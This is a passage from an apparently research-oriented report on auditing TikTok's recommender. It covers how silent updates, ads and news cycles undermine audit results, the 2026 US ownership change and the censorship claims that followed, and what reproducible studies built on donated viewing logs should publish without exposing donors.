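An audit's result can become outdated even if TikTok never announces a change. Boeker and Urman noticed that the difference between twin feeds regularly dropped around weekends. They suspected that software updates were the cause, and smoothed the drops out of their data. If they were right, the recommender changed several times during an experiment that lasted less than two months. Even an exact date may not identify a single version of the recommender, since TikTok can run two at once, as in the safety test that Stanciuc reported.

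Changes to the interface can alter a result even if TikTok ranks videos the same way. If advertisements grow from none of the feed to a quarter of it, a topic that stays at 10% of ordinary videos falls from 10% to 7.5% of everything shown. Changes to the data package can have similar effects. If TikTok shortens the history from six months to three, a later panel will contain less of each person's past, and researchers will find fewer matches with earlier behaviour.

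The pool of videos changes fastest. A sports final or an election can double a topic's share within days, and the videos later disappear or lose their audience. Researchers can partly allow for this by repeating the same measurement on a schedule and including topics unrelated to the news. If political and cooking videos both become less common on the same day, a change in the interface is a more likely explanation than political suppression.

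Nobody knows how long a typical finding lasts. Mosnar and colleagues repeated some scenarios after a short interval and found no significant differences, but more than three years separated their audit from Boeker and Urman's. Audits would have to be repeated regularly to show when a result stopped holding.

### TikTok's change of ownership in the United States

On 22 January 2026, a new joint venture took over TikTok in the United States. American investors own most of it, and TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, kept 19.9%. According to the founding announcement, posted on the investor Silver Lake's website, the venture will retrain, test and update the recommender on American users' data.

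The venture says it is retraining the recommender, but outsiders don't know what has changed or when. Markey (2026), a US senator, wrote to the venture in May that ByteDance still licensed the algorithm to it. He asked whether the retraining covered the whole recommender, what data it used and when the new version would reach users, because the venture had not disclosed any of this. In July the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) wrote in the summary of *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* that the venture "has revised" the algorithm. But the Office relied on a letter from the venture's lawyer, who had written in March that the retraining was still under way.

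Users soon suspected political censorship. Benjamin Guinaudeau, who later worked on the French protest study, and other researchers examined public posts for Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). Posts mentioning Trump or immigration enforcement fell almost to zero on 25 January, but so did posts about recipes and the Oscars. This fits TikTok's explanation that its servers had failed. The researchers found no evidence of widespread suppression but couldn't rule out subtler changes. Allyn (2026) quotes a warning that such changes are nearly impossible to detect without more data from TikTok.

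The Good Authority researchers asked readers to donate their data because public posts couldn't show whether For You feeds had become less political. There seems to be no published panel that spans the change in ownership. Ibrahim and Girmay's records begin in April, after the takeover. Pecher and colleagues ran bots in September and January but gave the two groups different instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of new ownership.

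Researchers had only a short time to create such a panel. If a file holds three months of history, one requested on 1 March 2026 would have covered about seven weeks before the takeover and five weeks after it. By late April, a new file would have contained nothing from before the takeover. Researchers now need files that people had already saved, unusually long histories, or recordings that were already running before the takeover. They would also need donors from another country, such as Canada, to help separate the effects of the new ownership from changes that affected TikTok everywhere.

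### What a repeatable audit would publish

Other researchers can repeat an audit only if they know exactly how the original team collected and analysed the data. The table lists what a study based on donated logs should publish.

| Material | What others could do with it |
|---|---|
| Extraction script, with an invented sample file | Detect changes in the package's format |
| Dates of each request, and of the first and last view in each log | Compare the same periods |
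| App version, device and country | Separate phone from website use, and the American service from others |
| Recruitment text, payment, and numbers lost at each step | Judge whether two panels are comparable |
| Labelling instructions, model version and hand-labelled videos | Test a new model against the old one |
| Code for the measure and its baseline | Apply the same measure to new logs |

The data packages don't show which version of the app a donor used for each view, so researchers would have to ask donors or record it separately.

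Sharing the logs themselves is harder. Removing a donor's name doesn't make a log anonymous, because a friend may know some of the videos that person watched. Suppose a friend remembers three videos, each of which appears in 5% of the logs. If watching one doesn't change the chance of watching the others, only about one log in 8,000 will contain all three. In a panel of 1,000, the friend could probably identify the donor's log and read months of viewing history. A public comment carries a similar risk, since it links a username to a video and a time.

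Researchers can instead share derived data, such as the number of videos on each topic that each donor saw each week. Others could then recalculate averages and margins of error with the donor as the unit of analysis. But they couldn't test a different definition of a finished video or correct the topic labels, because both require data on individual views. Even weekly counts can identify someone with an unusual interest, so researchers may have to merge rare topics.

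A separate list of the videos in the panel, without any record of who saw them, would help with the problem that Mosnar and colleagues faced. Later teams could check how the pool of videos had changed or relabel the old ones. The list should leave out videos that only a few donors saw, since some may come from donors' friends, but this would also remove the niche videos that matter most to studies of personalisation.

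For analyses that need full logs, the original team can keep the data on a secure server, run other researchers' code and release only the combined results. Donors need to know this before they agree to take part, and the team needs funding to maintain the server for years. Bot audits face fewer limits on sharing data because they don't record any real person's viewing. Pecher and colleagues have published their analysis code and offer their anonymised data to researchers on request.
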